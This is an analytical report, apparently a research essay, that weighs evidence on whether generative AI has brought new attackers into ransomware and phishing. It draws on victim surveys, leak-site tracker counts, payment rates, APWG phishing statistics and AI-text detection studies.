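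Victims cannot easily tell whether AI made an attack more effective, because they would have to compare it with the same attack carried out without AI, and they have seen only one version. Usually they cannot even tell whether the attackers used AI. The owner of the furniture wholesaler in the earlier example can see a ransom note, encrypted files and perhaps the email that started the attack. If the affiliate used a model to translate the note, write the email or sort through the stolen files, that happened on the affiliate's own computer, where the owner could not see it.

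A survey respondent can judge whether an email was convincing. Of the victims Proofpoint surveyed, 40 per cent said that employees had not suspected the attack because it looked authentic, which the company calls evidence that AI is making deception harder to spot. But an email can look authentic without AI, since phishing kits are older than generative AI and some human criminals write well.

A fluent phishing email is weak evidence that the attacker used AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of phishing emails written with AI are fluent, and so are 60 per cent of the others. A fluent email is then 1.5 times as likely if the attacker used AI as if they did not. A victim's confidence that AI was used should therefore depend mainly on what share of phishing she already thought involved it.

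| Belief before seeing the email that the attacker used AI | Belief after seeing that it is fluent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 86% |

A survey of such victims would mostly record what they already believed, and news coverage helps form those beliefs. Hutchins argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that any attack involving AI makes headlines while ordinary phishing does not.

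Proofpoint's figures show that respondents cannot have been thinking only of phishing emails. Only 34 per cent of incidents began with email-based deception, yet 65 per cent of victims credited AI with making the attack more effective. At least 31 per cent of victims must therefore have credited AI in an attack that began some other way. AI may have helped in those attacks too, for instance by writing scripts, but victims would find that harder to see than a well-written email.

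The differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. In the United States, 81 per cent of victims said AI had made the attack more effective, and Proofpoint suggests that American organisations face more sophisticated impersonation. But if the 953 respondents were spread evenly over the 12 countries, only about 79 would be American, and only some of them had been attacked. Americans may also be more inclined to name AI as a cause.

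Victims can report what happened inside their own organisations far more reliably than they can judge the attacker's software. Sophos (2026), another security company, commissioned a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. They answered questions about ransom payments, recovery costs and recovery times, and a company knows whether it paid and how long its systems were down.

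### What practitioners' opinions are good for

Some polls ask security staff about attackers in general. *Cybersecurity Insider Survey* (Underhill, 2026) reported a poll in which the trade site eSecurity Planet asked newsletter subscribers whether AI was creating "a new generation of skilled threat actors". Of the respondents, 47.1 per cent said yes, because AI helps attackers improve their technical skills. Another 29.4 per cent said that AI mainly lowers the barrier to entry, and 23.5 per cent said that real expertise is still necessary.

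The site sent the question to "thousands" of subscribers but did not publish how many replied. The three percentages match 8, 5 and 4 answers out of 17, though larger totals would also fit. If only 17 people replied, one different answer would have moved a result by about six points. The shares add up to 100, so each respondent apparently picked a single answer. Someone who thought that AI both improves skills and lowers the barrier would have had to choose, so the 29.4 per cent may understate support for a wider pool of attackers. However many people replied, the poll measured subscribers' opinions and did not count attackers.

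Surveys of small numbers of executives have similar limits. Halcyon (2026), which sells ransomware protection, commissioned a survey of 100 American security leaders and found that only 6 per cent thought AI had improved their defences. This figure may fairly reflect their frustration, but it depends as much on the defensive products they had bought as on what attackers were doing.

Longer conversations are more useful. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025, mostly run by Google researchers in Google offices. The 43 participants were experts on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Hacking was not a topic. Each six-hour session included a lesson on generative AI, which the researchers acknowledge may have shaped what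 people said. They also warn against treating the findings as representative.

Many participants said that AI had lowered barriers to entry. One scams expert imagined honest people noticing how easy fraud had become and asking, "Why don't I just do it?" This states the wider-pool hypothesis clearly, but it is a prediction about people who had not yet acted. Participants also described one scammer supervising many chatbots, each talking to a victim, which would increase output.

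Other contributions described what people had seen themselves. A child safety expert recognised a victim of past abuse, by then an adult, in newly made images that looked almost photographic. This is much stronger evidence of AI use than a fluent email, because nobody could have photographed those scenes at the time. Other participants noted that faking such images used to take time and skill with Photoshop. Making the image is much of the crime in image abuse, so a tool that makes images can let in people who could not have committed it before. Breaking into a company network takes several other abilities as well.

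Opinions of this kind are useful for working out how AI might change attacks, and they can signal a change long before it appears in official statistics. An expert's account of a case they have handled deserves more weight than their guess about attackers in general, but neither can show what percentage of attacks use AI.

### Proving that one attack used AI

A sound percentage would have to start from individual attacks, and an investigator has four main ways to prove that an attacker used AI.

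One way to show that attackers use AI is to find malware that uses a model while it runs. Researchers found instructions to a model in the code of a program they named PromptLock. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, the program ran a downloadable OpenAI model locally and had it write malicious scripts during the attack. This was excellent proof of AI use, but PromptLock turned out to be a university experiment, and no criminal had attacked anyone with it. This kind of proof also misses most of the ways an attacker could use AI. For example, malware that a model wrote beforehand need not contain any instructions to a model.

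Investigators may also recover an attacker's prompts or chat histories from a server or a seized computer, but only if the attacker saved them somewhere investigators could reach and did not delete them. Most victims do not pay for an investigation thorough enough to look for them.

AI companies hold records of what their users typed, but each company sees only its own service and has to recognise which users are attackers. A model running on the attacker's own machine, as in PromptLock, leaves no such record. The company may also be unable to tell whether a suspicious request led to an attack.

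Finally, attackers who confess can explain what the AI contributed, which other kinds of evidence often leave unclear. But police catch few attackers, and a court case may come years after the attack. Defendants also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the tool's role.

Investigators sometimes resort to judging from the style of the code whether AI wrote it. Siegel and colleagues cite news reports about a malicious script that "looks AI-written". Such guesses can be wrong in either direction, since people also write tidy, well-commented code and attackers can edit what a model produces.

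Because each kind of proof misses cases, the number of proven cases is a minimum. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 attacks involve AI, and that investigators thoroughly examine 100 attacks chosen at random. About 40 of these will have involved AI. If AI use leaves proof a quarter of the time, the investigators will establish it in ten cases. The true share follows from a simple formula:

*share of attacks using AI = proven cases ÷ (attacks investigated × chance that AI use leaves proof)*

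Here that is 10 ÷ (100 × 0.25), or 40 per cent, although proven cases make up only 10 per cent of the investigated attacks and 1 per cent of all attacks. Nobody has a good estimate of the last factor, set here at 0.25. Researchers could estimate it by staging attacks with and without AI and asking investigators to work out which used it. The factor would also change as models, attackers' habits and investigators' tools changed.

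Some attackers are probably also more likely than others to leave proof that they used AI. Leaving a chat history on a hijacked server is careless, and careless attackers are more likely to be beginners. Proven cases could therefore make AI users look less skilled than they are, and seem to support the wider-pool hypothesis even if experienced criminals used AI as often as beginners.

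## Can ransomware leak sites show that there are more attackers?

Ransomware victims rarely know much about who attacked them, but attackers often name their victims on leak sites under a group's brand. Researchers can use these posts to count groups as well as attacks. If AI had brought many new people into ransomware, some of them should be posting under new names.

### How trackers collect the posts

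Two public websites, Ransomware.live and RansomLook.io, supply much of the data. According to *The State of Ransomware in the U.S*, by the antivirus company Emsisoft, they follow leak sites, criminal forums and Telegram channels and record new claims. Emsisoft's *The State of Ransomware in Q2 2026* (2026) counts 24,278 claims on one site and 24,270 on the other between January 2023 and June 2026, and treats the agreement as a sign of reliability. It gives the gap as 3.9 per cent, but a difference of eight claims is about 0.03 per cent. The agreement suggests that both sites copy the posts accurately, but it isn't evidence that the posts are true, because both sites copy posts from the same criminals. The two sites' counts for single groups also differ. For 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *Top Ransomware Trends of 2025* gives Qilin, the most active group, 1,001 victims on one site and 973 on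 the other.

Security companies also keep their own lists. GuidePoint Security, an American firm, adds other vendors' research, its own cases and posts on criminal forums, according to SecurityBrief's *Ransomware hits record high as Qilin tops threat list* (2026). Comparitech, a technology website, includes attacks that the victim has acknowledged. Each tracker has to decide how to count a company that appears on two leak sites, or a group that steals files without encrypting anything.

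The totals for 2025 are fairly close together. The figures for Searchlight Cyber, which monitors the dark web, come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Record Number of Ransomware Victims and Groups in 2025* (2026), GuidePoint's from TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds*, Comparitech's from its own *Ransomware roundup*, and Emsisoft's from Tech Newsday's *Ransomware attacks jumped more than 50% in 2025, report finds* (2026). The approximate 2024 totals for Searchlight and GuidePoint are calculated from their 2025 totals and growth rates.

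| Tracker | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchlight Cyber | about 5,740 | 7,458 | 30% |
| GuidePoint Security | about 4,760 | 7,515 | 58% |
| Comparitech | 5,631 | 7,419 | 32% |
| Emsisoft, from the two public websites | 6,129 | more than 8,000 | more than 30% |

The trackers' counts differ much more for 2024 than for 2025. GuidePoint's growth rate is nearly twice the others' because its list for 2024 was the shortest, so some of the extra growth may come from better collection. Trackers can even differ on whether the number of victims rose or fell. Check Point, the security company that studied FunkSec, counted 2,285 victims in the first quarter of 2025 and 2,122 a year later, a fall of 7.1 per cent. GuidePoint's count for the same two quarters rose 3.5 per cent, from 2,063 to 2,135, according to Security Point Break's *Ransomware Victims Climb in Q1 as Threat Landscape Shifts*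 (2026).

### Victims and groups since 2022

Black Kite, which sells ratings of companies' cyber risk, counts victims in years that run from April to March. Its *The Business of Ransomware* gives 2,708 victims for the year to March 2023, 4,893 for the year to March 2024 and 6,046 for the year to March 2025. The figure for the year to March 2026 was 7,551, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026).

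The steepest rise, 81 per cent, came in the year to March 2024, when criminals had only the early chatbots. Growth then slowed to 24 and 25 per cent over the next two years, although the tools improved greatly. If AI were the main cause, growth would be expected to speed up as the tools improved. The most recent months fit that explanation better, since Black Kite counted 60 per cent more victims between October 2025 and March 2026 than in the previous six months.

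The quarterly figures below for victims, groups and concentration are Check Point's. They come from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025), *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The last column gives the average number of victims per group outside the ten largest.

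| Quarter | Victims listed | Active groups | Share of the ten largest | Victims per smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% | 8 |
| July to September 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 56% | 9 |
| January to March 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% | 10 |
| April to June 2026 | 2,139 | 93 | 58% | 11 |
| July to September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% | 13 |

The figure in the first row is probably too low. Emsisoft's two websites averaged over 1,500 victims a quarter in 2024, so some of the growth since then may come from Check Point finding more sites. The last row is better supported. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Comparitech also counted a record for that quarter, 2,627 attacks. *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security firm NCC counted 1,073 victims in August alone, close to Check Point's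 1,042.

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number of victims rose by 78 per cent, the number of groups by 38 per cent, and the average number of victims per group by 29 per cent. The increase in groups therefore accounts for somewhat over half of the growth in victims, and the increase in victims per group accounts for the rest.

### Why one tracker sees consolidation and another fragmentation

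In May 2026 Check Point reported that ransomware was consolidating. The number of victims had fallen 12.2 per cent from 2,416 in the previous quarter, and the ten largest groups accounted for 71.1 per cent of them. Black Kite saw a more fragmented market in the twelve months to March 2026. It counted 61 new groups in that year and 146 active groups by June.

Descriptions of ransomware as fragmenting and as consolidating can both be correct, because the number of groups can rise while the largest groups' share of victims also rises. Suppose the ten largest groups list 700 victims in one quarter and 50 small groups list six each, a total of 1,000. In the next quarter, the ten largest list 900 and 75 small groups list four each, a total of 1,200. The number of groups has risen from 60 to 85, and the top ten's share of victims has risen from 70 to 75 per cent.

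The number of active groups also depends on the length of the period counted. Searchlight counted 93 in the second half of 2025 but 124 in the whole year, according to Digitalisation World's *Ransomware surge*. GuidePoint also counted 124 for the year, but only 77 in the third quarter. Many groups last a few months, so a longer period includes more of them. Black Kite's 146 active groups and Check Point's 93 for the quarter that ended in June 2026 may therefore be much the same criminals. Counts for the same period also vary with the tracker used. From its two websites, Emsisoft put the number of groups active in 2025 at 126 to 141, according to TechRadar's *Takedowns and arrests didn't slow down ransomware in 2025*.

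Check Point counted 85 groups at the peak in the third quarter of 2025 and 71 in the first quarter of 2026, but the fall came before the end of 2025. The company reported that 14 groups had disappeared since the fourth quarter and 21 new names had appeared, which implies no more than 64 groups in the fourth quarter. The number of groups was therefore already rising again when the company announced consolidation. GuidePoint also saw a fall in late 2025, from 77 groups in the third quarter to 69 in the fourth, but it found no recovery in the first quarter of 2026, when it counted 68.

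The fragmentation before 2026 was also less steady than Check Point described. The top ten's share was 68 per cent at the start of 2024 and 71 per cent at the start of 2025, then fell to 63 and 56 per cent before returning to 71. Because the share can move by 15 points in six months, it is poor evidence of a lasting change in who carries out attacks.

### What a wider pool predicts

If AI lowered the barrier to entry, leak sites should show many new groups with few victims each, and the people running those groups should be new to ransomware.

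The number of new groups fits the prediction, especially in the latest figures. Check Point counted 45 new groups in the first nine months of 2025, an average of 15 a quarter. It counted 21 new names in the first quarter of 2026 and 42 in the third. Most of the 21 listed fewer than ten victims, as did 47 of the 85 groups active in the third quarter of 2025. The timing also fits, because users of criminal forums had taken up coding agents at the start of 2026.

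Smaller groups also accounted for most of the increase to the record. Listings rose by 691 from the second to the third quarter of 2026, and groups outside the ten largest added about 536 of these.

But the average number of victims per smaller group rose from nine to 13 in a year. An influx of beginners with two or three victims each should have lowered that average, unless the established small groups became much more active. A few active groups just below the top ten could explain the rise, as could newcomers who were already skilled.

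Many of the new names also disappear quickly. Of the 117 brands in the latest quarter, 66 had also listed victims in the quarter before and 51 had not. According to *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026), that earlier quarter had 91 brands (Check Point had first announced 93), so 25 of them stopped posting. One newcomer, Orova, appeared in July, listed 35 victims in August and listed only two in September.

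Emsisoft argues that new attackers learn the trade in small groups before moving up to the big brands. That would mean a wider pool of attackers, and it could happen without AI. But Emsisoft inferred this from the number of brands and had no information about the people behind them.

Beginners may join an existing ransomware group instead of starting their own. Qilin lets its affiliates keep 80 to 85 per cent of the ransom, and LockBit asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. If a hundred beginners joined these two programmes, the number of groups would not change, and the beginners' victims would appear under the existing names. Leak sites could therefore miss an increase in the number of attackers.

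Leak sites also miss attackers who use no brand. Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases for victims, calls these "lone wolves". In Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), they account for 6 per cent of the company's cases in the third quarter of 2026, the same share as The Gentlemen, the largest group in those cases. Some could be beginners. Coveware also reports a growing market share for "rogue affiliate" models, which suggests that others used to work for the big brands.

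### Experienced criminals under new names

Police action can increase the number of ransomware groups without adding any attackers. Until early 2024, LockBit accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of all listed victims. Operation Cronos, an international police action, then seized its data and disrupted its systems. Check Point observes that takedowns like this mostly hit the operators, while the affiliates stay free. Some join another programme, and others open their own leak site, which a tracker records as a new group.

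The end of RansomHub, which had been one of the largest brands, shows the process in more detail. After it closed in April 2025, Qilin and DragonForce competed for its "orphaned" affiliates, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* (2025). Qilin rose from an average of 36 victims a month before the closure to 75 a month in the third quarter, INC Ransom from 23 to 39, and Play from 28 to 33. Together these three groups gained 60 victims a month, compared with the roughly 46 a month that RansomHub had listed in 2024 by Siegel and colleagues' count.

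If displaced affiliates were the whole explanation, the number of brands would rise while the number of victims stayed about the same. This happened in mid-2025. Between the second and third quarters, listings fell only slightly, from 1,607 to 1,592, while the number of groups reached a record and the top ten groups' share of listings fell from 63 to 56 per cent.

Displaced affiliates are a weaker explanation for 2026. Qilin, The Gentlemen, INC Ransom, Akira and DragonForce stayed in the top ten all year, so no collapse on RansomHub's scale forced large numbers of affiliates to find new groups. LockBit, which had relaunched in September 2025, did shrink in every quarter of 2026. But it listed only 163 victims in the first quarter, while smaller groups listed 536 more victims in the third quarter than in the second. Affiliates could also choose to leave a programme that was still operating,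 and leak sites do not show how many do.

The Gentlemen, the most successful new brand of the period, began with such a departure. Its founder, who uses the name Hastalamuerte, had worked with Embargo, LockBit and Medusa before joining Qilin, and left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The new group had access to about 14,700 already compromised FortiGate devices, which are firewalls for company networks. It posted 32 victims on the day its leak site opened, according to GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026 it listed 339 victims, second only to Qilin's 366.

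AI did play a part in the group's growth. Internal chats that leaked in 2026 showed a core team of about nine people who used AI coding assistants to build their tools faster. Check Point presents this as proof of how little a top-three ransomware business now needs, but the team also had an experienced founder, a network of affiliates and thousands of hijacked firewalls. Their case suggests that AI increases output, and perhaps that it can also raise the number of groups without adding attackers. If AI helps an experienced affiliate write the software he used to rent, he can leave the operator and start his own brand.

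Rebranding has a similar effect. Small groups that adopt new identities have made police work less effective, according to SC Media's *Ransomware growth undeterred by crackdowns, report finds* (2026). A tracker that does not recognise the people behind a new identity counts one group as gone and another as new. Devman, which split from DragonForce in July 2025 and listed 82 victims in the last quarter of that year, looked like a newcomer, but its operator was a former affiliate of Conti and Black Basta. Coinbase Cartel, also thought to be an offshoot of DragonForce, turned out to have links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data.

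People can start a genuinely new group more easily by using the leaked code of LockBit 3.0 or Conti. The NCSC and NCA had described both leaks by September 2023, so the leaks could have contributed to the early growth but do not explain a jump three years later. Leak-site posts do not record which program encrypted the files, so nobody can tell from them how many new brands use leaked code.

Some attackers also extort companies without using ransomware. The Silent Ransom Group, whose chats also leaked, tricks employees by phone and email, copies files from the company's online services and threatens to publish them. Coveware describes this as cheap and quick because the attackers skip the laborious step of encrypting a network. This lowers the barrier to entry, as AI is supposed to, so more small groups on leak sites could reflect easier extortion rather than AI.

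### One flaw, hundreds of victims

One group can list hundreds of victims by exploiting a single software flaw. Cl0p, which specialises in such attacks, listed about 390 victims in the first quarter of 2025 after attacking users of Cleo's file-transfer software. Williams had credited AI with the 126 per cent jump in ransomware that quarter, but on Check Point's figures, these victims account for about 30 per cent of the rise from a year earlier.

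The burst also distorted later comparisons. Listings fell by 7.1 per cent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, but they rose by 5.3 per cent if Cl0p is excluded from both. The burst also made the market look more concentrated. The top ten groups, including Cl0p, had 71 per cent of victims at the start of 2025, while the other nine had about 65 per cent of the victims that remain when Cl0p's are excluded. Much of the apparent fragmentation in the following quarter may have been due to the end of Cl0p's campaign.

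According to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), Akira also had a surge, with record volumes between July and August because of one vulnerability.

National figures are even easier to distort. Thailand entered the ten most affected countries for the first time in early 2026, and The Gentlemen accounted for 53 per cent of its listed victims. Check Point attributes this to the group's hijacked firewalls, many of which happened to be in Thailand. Someone who saw only the national total might have suspected a wave of new attackers.

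In campaigns of this kind, many victims who use the same product appear under one brand within weeks. The growth in late 2026 was instead spread over more than a hundred groups, and the two largest, Qilin and The Gentlemen, together listed only a quarter of the victims. Many groups exploiting the same flaw at once could still produce such a rise, and leak-site posts do not show how the attackers got in.

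### When fewer victims pay

Groups mostly list victims who refuse to pay, so the number of listings depends on the payment rate:

*victims listed = attacks × (1 − share of victims who pay)*

Suppose 1,000 attacks take place each year. If 40 per cent of victims pay, the groups list the other 600. If only 25 per cent pay the next year, they list 750. Listings have risen by a quarter, although the number of attacks is the same. In the four-factor product, visibility has risen and the number of attackers has not changed.

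Actual payment rates have fallen much further than this. Check Point puts the rate at about 23 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 85 per cent in 2019. By the formula, that fall alone would raise listings from 150 to 770 per 1,000 attacks, a fivefold increase. Comparing leak-site listings from the late 2010s with today's would therefore mostly measure the growth in victims' refusal to pay.

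Falling payment rates have had a much smaller effect on listings over the past year. Check Point estimated that 25 to 40 per cent of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, nearly 80 per cent of Coveware's cases ended without payment. If the number of attacks had stayed the same, a fall in the payment rate from 40 to 20 per cent would have raised listings by a third. Listings rose by 78 per cent, so even with that fall, attacks must have grown by about a third. If the rate started at 25 per cent, the fall in payments would leave nearly all of the growth in listings unexplained.

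A fall in the payment rate cannot have caused the jump in listings between the second and third quarters of 2026 either, because Coveware saw a slight increase in the share of victims who paid. Future falls could also have only a limited effect, because with 20 per cent paying, a complete end to payments would raise listings by only 25 per cent.

These calculations assume that Coveware's clients are typical, which they may not be. Comparitech cites a Sophos survey in which nearly half of companies paid. The calculations also assume that groups list every victim who refuses to pay. Check Point found more than 15 victims of the relaunched LockBit in September 2025, and the group had not listed any of them at the time. If groups start listing more of the victims who refuse, listings rise just as they do when fewer victims pay.

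Lower payments also give attackers a reason to attack more often. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found that the total paid to ransomware groups fell by 35 per cent in 2024 even though reported incidents increased. Check Point puts the total for 2025 at more than $820 million. An affiliate whose victims pay half as often has to attack twice as many to earn the same. This would increase the number of attacks even without AI, while lower payments give newcomers less reason to start. Any growth in the number of attackers in these years happened while the average attack was becoming less profitable.

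### False claims, old claims and FunkSec

Some posts do not correspond to any new attack. DeadLock listed most of its victims in one batch in July 2026, apparently from older attacks that it had not posted before. Check Point was unsure whether LockBit had recycled or invented some of its claims in early 2026. Targets had confirmed only 1,173 (16 per cent) of the 7,419 attacks that Comparitech recorded in 2025. Many of the others are surely real, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet, but a leak site gives no way to tell which.

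FunkSec shows why this matters for the wider-pool hypothesis. The group appeared in late 2024 and, according to Check Point, listed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other ransomware group. Check Point judged its members to be inexperienced and concluded that AI had probably helped them write their malware. On a chart of leak-site posts, beginners using AI appeared to have overtaken the professionals within weeks.

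Check Point also found that much of the data FunkSec published came from older leaks by political hackers, so the number of companies the group had broken into was uncertain and probably much smaller than it claimed. Counts of its claims also vary. Siegel and colleagues used a count of 74 attacks for all of 2024, fewer than Check Point counted in one month. The case is decent evidence that AI helped inexperienced people produce ransomware, but weak evidence that they could get into company networks, which was the harder part before AI.

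New groups have the strongest reason to exaggerate, because they need a reputation before victims will take their threats seriously or affiliates will join them. Posting a false claim takes no hacking skill, and a chatbot can help to write it. The small, recent groups whose numbers matter most for the wider-pool hypothesis therefore make the least trustworthy posts. Counting only confirmed attacks would remove most of the false claims, but it would also remove 84 per cent of the list by Comparitech's figures, including every real victim who never spoke publicly.

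## Has AI changed how much phishing there is, and who sends it?

The effects of AI should appear in phishing sooner than in ransomware. Phishing often comes at the start of an attack, long before a victim's name appears on a leak site, and it is largely writing, which generative AI does well. In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC expected AI to help novices more with phishing than with any other stage of an attack. If AI has brought new people into cybercrime, some of them should be sending phishing messages.

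### What the phishing counts contain

The best-known series of phishing counts comes from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. Its members and the public forward phishing emails to it, and members also submit the addresses of fake websites. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) defines an "attack" as a unique phishing site. A phisher may send every recipient a different address that leads to the same page, so APWG reduces the addresses to their common base and counts the site once. It also counts email campaigns, which it distinguishes by subject line.

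Neither figure measures the number of messages, senders or victims, so a site advertised in ten emails counts the same as one advertised in ten million.

Companies that filter email count messages instead. Microsoft recorded about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise in the first quarter of 2026. In this fraud, the sender poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee for money. That is about 11 times the number of phishing sites APWG counted that quarter, although it covers only one kind of fraud.

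The table gives APWG's counts in millions of sites. Each yearly total is the sum of the quarterly counts, and the 2025 total is slightly above the 3.8 million that APWG (2026) announced.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 4.74 |
| 2023 | 1.62 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 4.99 |
| 2024 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 3.76 |
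| 2025 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 3.88 |
| 2026 | 0.97 | 1.07 | | | |

The quarterly phishing count passed a million before ChatGPT was released. It peaked just after the release, fell by 38 per cent within six months, and has not returned to that peak. In the latest quarter, it was slightly lower than in the same quarter of 2022.

The choice of starting point therefore matters a great deal. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 311 per cent rise between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025 when discussing AI's effect on phishing. Nearly all of that rise had happened by the second quarter of 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

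### What moved the totals

The fall in 2023 had at least one cause unrelated to AI. The company Freenom gave away domain names (website addresses) under five country endings, including .tk and .ml. According to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape 2023*, Freenom domains were used in 14 per cent of phishing attacks worldwide in past years. Meta sued Freenom, and Krebs on Security (2023) quotes Meta's complaint that the company kept licensing domains to customers after receiving notices of phishing.

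Freenom stopped registrations in January 2023. According to gHacks' *Number of new country code phishing domains dropped significantly thanks to Meta*, phishers registered 72,000 country-code domains that month, fewer than 20,000 in February and about 12,000 in April. Greg Aaron, who edits APWG's reports, said phishers used up their remaining free domains in early and mid-2023.

Freenom probably doesn't account for the whole decline. Losing 14 per cent of the sites in the peak quarter would have reduced the total by about 0.23 million, but it fell by 0.62 million. Phishers may have relied on Freenom more that winter than in earlier years, or something else may have changed as well.

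Phishers also found substitutes. Domain Name Wire (2024) reports that the share of phishing domains with newer, cheap endings rose from 25 to 42 per cent in a year, and that use of free subdomains, such as blog addresses, rose by 51 per cent. The supply of cheap addresses affects how many phishing sites appear. A wave of newcomers using chatbots in spring 2023 could have gone unnoticed in the totals because existing phishers were losing their free domains at the same time.

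A second series, compiled by the consultancy Interisle, combines APWG's data with reports from three other providers (CircleID, 2024). Interisle counted 1,850,392 attacks in the year to April 2023, up from about 1.12 million a year earlier (cctld.ru, *The Number of Phishing Attacks Tripled Over the Past Three Years*). The following year it counted 1.9 million, a rise of about 3 per cent, while APWG's count fell by 19 per cent over nearly the same period. Interisle's total was also less than half of APWG's, although it draws on APWG's reports.

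Reporting can change too. APWG warns that email systems sometimes treat phishing messages as harmful and stop users from forwarding them. The number of campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of phishing sites rose by 9 per cent. Campaigns then recovered to 83,951 in the second quarter.

APWG's count of phishing sites rose sharply in June 2026, to 425,808, the most in any month since April 2023. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* series, which uses Interisle's data, also recorded 43 per cent more reports in May to July than in the previous three months. The two series share some data, but their agreement makes a real increase more likely. The increase came after a jump in AI's hacking abilities and shortly before the record quarter for ransomware listings. Neither series shows who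 sent the phishing.

Counts of phishing websites miss some phishing. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.9 million emails that APWG received between June 2025 and June 2026. In 18.2 per cent of them, the sender asked the recipient only to do something other than visit a website, such as phone a number or open an attachment.

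This share has grown sharply for fake invoices. In an older collection of phishing emails, 6.7 per cent of invoice emails asked the recipient to phone or message the sender in 2015, compared with 46.9 per cent in 2025. The older collection is much smaller and came from different mailboxes, but the two sets of emails look alike for 2025. APWG's main series no longer includes phishers who replace a fake payment page with a phone number, even if they send as many emails as before.

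### Phishing kits as a rival explanation

Phishing kits already give beginners much of what AI is supposed to provide, so cheaper or better kits, rather than AI, could explain a rise in the number of beginners. Kits also make phishing totals volatile, because many customers depend on one seller.

Suppose a phishing kit has 1,000 customers who each put up 20 sites a month. If police shut down the seller, those 20,000 sites disappear, but the customers are still free and may rent another kit the next month. If the seller instead adds a feature that doubles each customer's output, 20,000 more sites appear a month without any new attackers. Both changes affect attempts per attacker in the four-factor product.

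Microsoft saw something like the first case with Tycoon2FA, a kit for getting around two-step login. After a disruption to the service, its operators moved to other hosting companies and changed how they registered domains, and in early 2026 Microsoft described the result as a partial recovery. Microsoft also saw early signs of "device code phishing", which tricks a victim into approving the attacker's device on a genuine login page. Criminals could sometimes get this technique from a service called EvilTokens. Customers of such a service can adopt a new method without using AI themselves, even if the seller used AI to build it.

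### How researchers detect AI-written mail

Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda measured AI use in unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) needed emails whose origin was reasonably certain, so it used those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and assumed that people had written them all. Any of these emails that a detector flagged as AI-written counted as a false alarm, which gave the researchers the detector's false-alarm rate. They then ran the detector on later emails.

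The share of AI-written mail rose steadily after ChatGPT's release, reaching 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise by April 2025. The researchers call both estimates conservative.

This is much better evidence than the surveys of victims, because the same test was run on mail from before and after the change. But the 51 per cent figure is for spam, which includes unwanted advertising as well as crime. The 14 per cent figure is a better guide to targeted fraud. Both figures cover only mail that Barracuda recognised as unwanted, so if AI helps fraudsters get past the filter, the most successful AI-written messages are missing.

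Emails flagged as AI-written were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but conveyed about the same urgency. Some were reworded versions of a single message, apparently sent to test which wording got past filters and attracted clicks. Hao told Columbia's news service that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

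Rewording can also inflate other counts. APWG treats each new subject line as a campaign, so a sender who asks a chatbot for 50 versions can add 50 campaigns to its count. Park and colleagues removed exact duplicates from 3.8 million reported emails, but reworded copies remained. Criminals can vary their text without AI. One group of blackmail emails had subject lines that differed only in punctuation.

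### What a detector's mistakes do to the estimate

The share of mail that a detector flags depends on its errors as well as on how much AI-written mail there is:

*share flagged = AI share × detection rate + (1 − AI share) × false-alarm rate*

Suppose AI wrote 10 per cent of the emails in a collection, and the detector catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. In 1,000 emails, it flags 80 of the 100 that AI wrote and 18 of the 900 that people wrote, which makes 98, or 9.8 per cent. This is close to the true 10 per cent because the 18 false alarms nearly cancel the 20 missed emails.

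If the analyst knows both error rates, she can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

*AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

Here that gives (9.8 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 10 per cent. But the correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and the false-alarm rate can rise if people's own writing changes. Email company Mimecast lists "I hope this message finds you well" among the signs of a model's writing, but people use that phrase too. Someone who reads AI-written text all day may pick up its habits. Spammers often copy legitimate business emails, whose writers may have picked up those habits.

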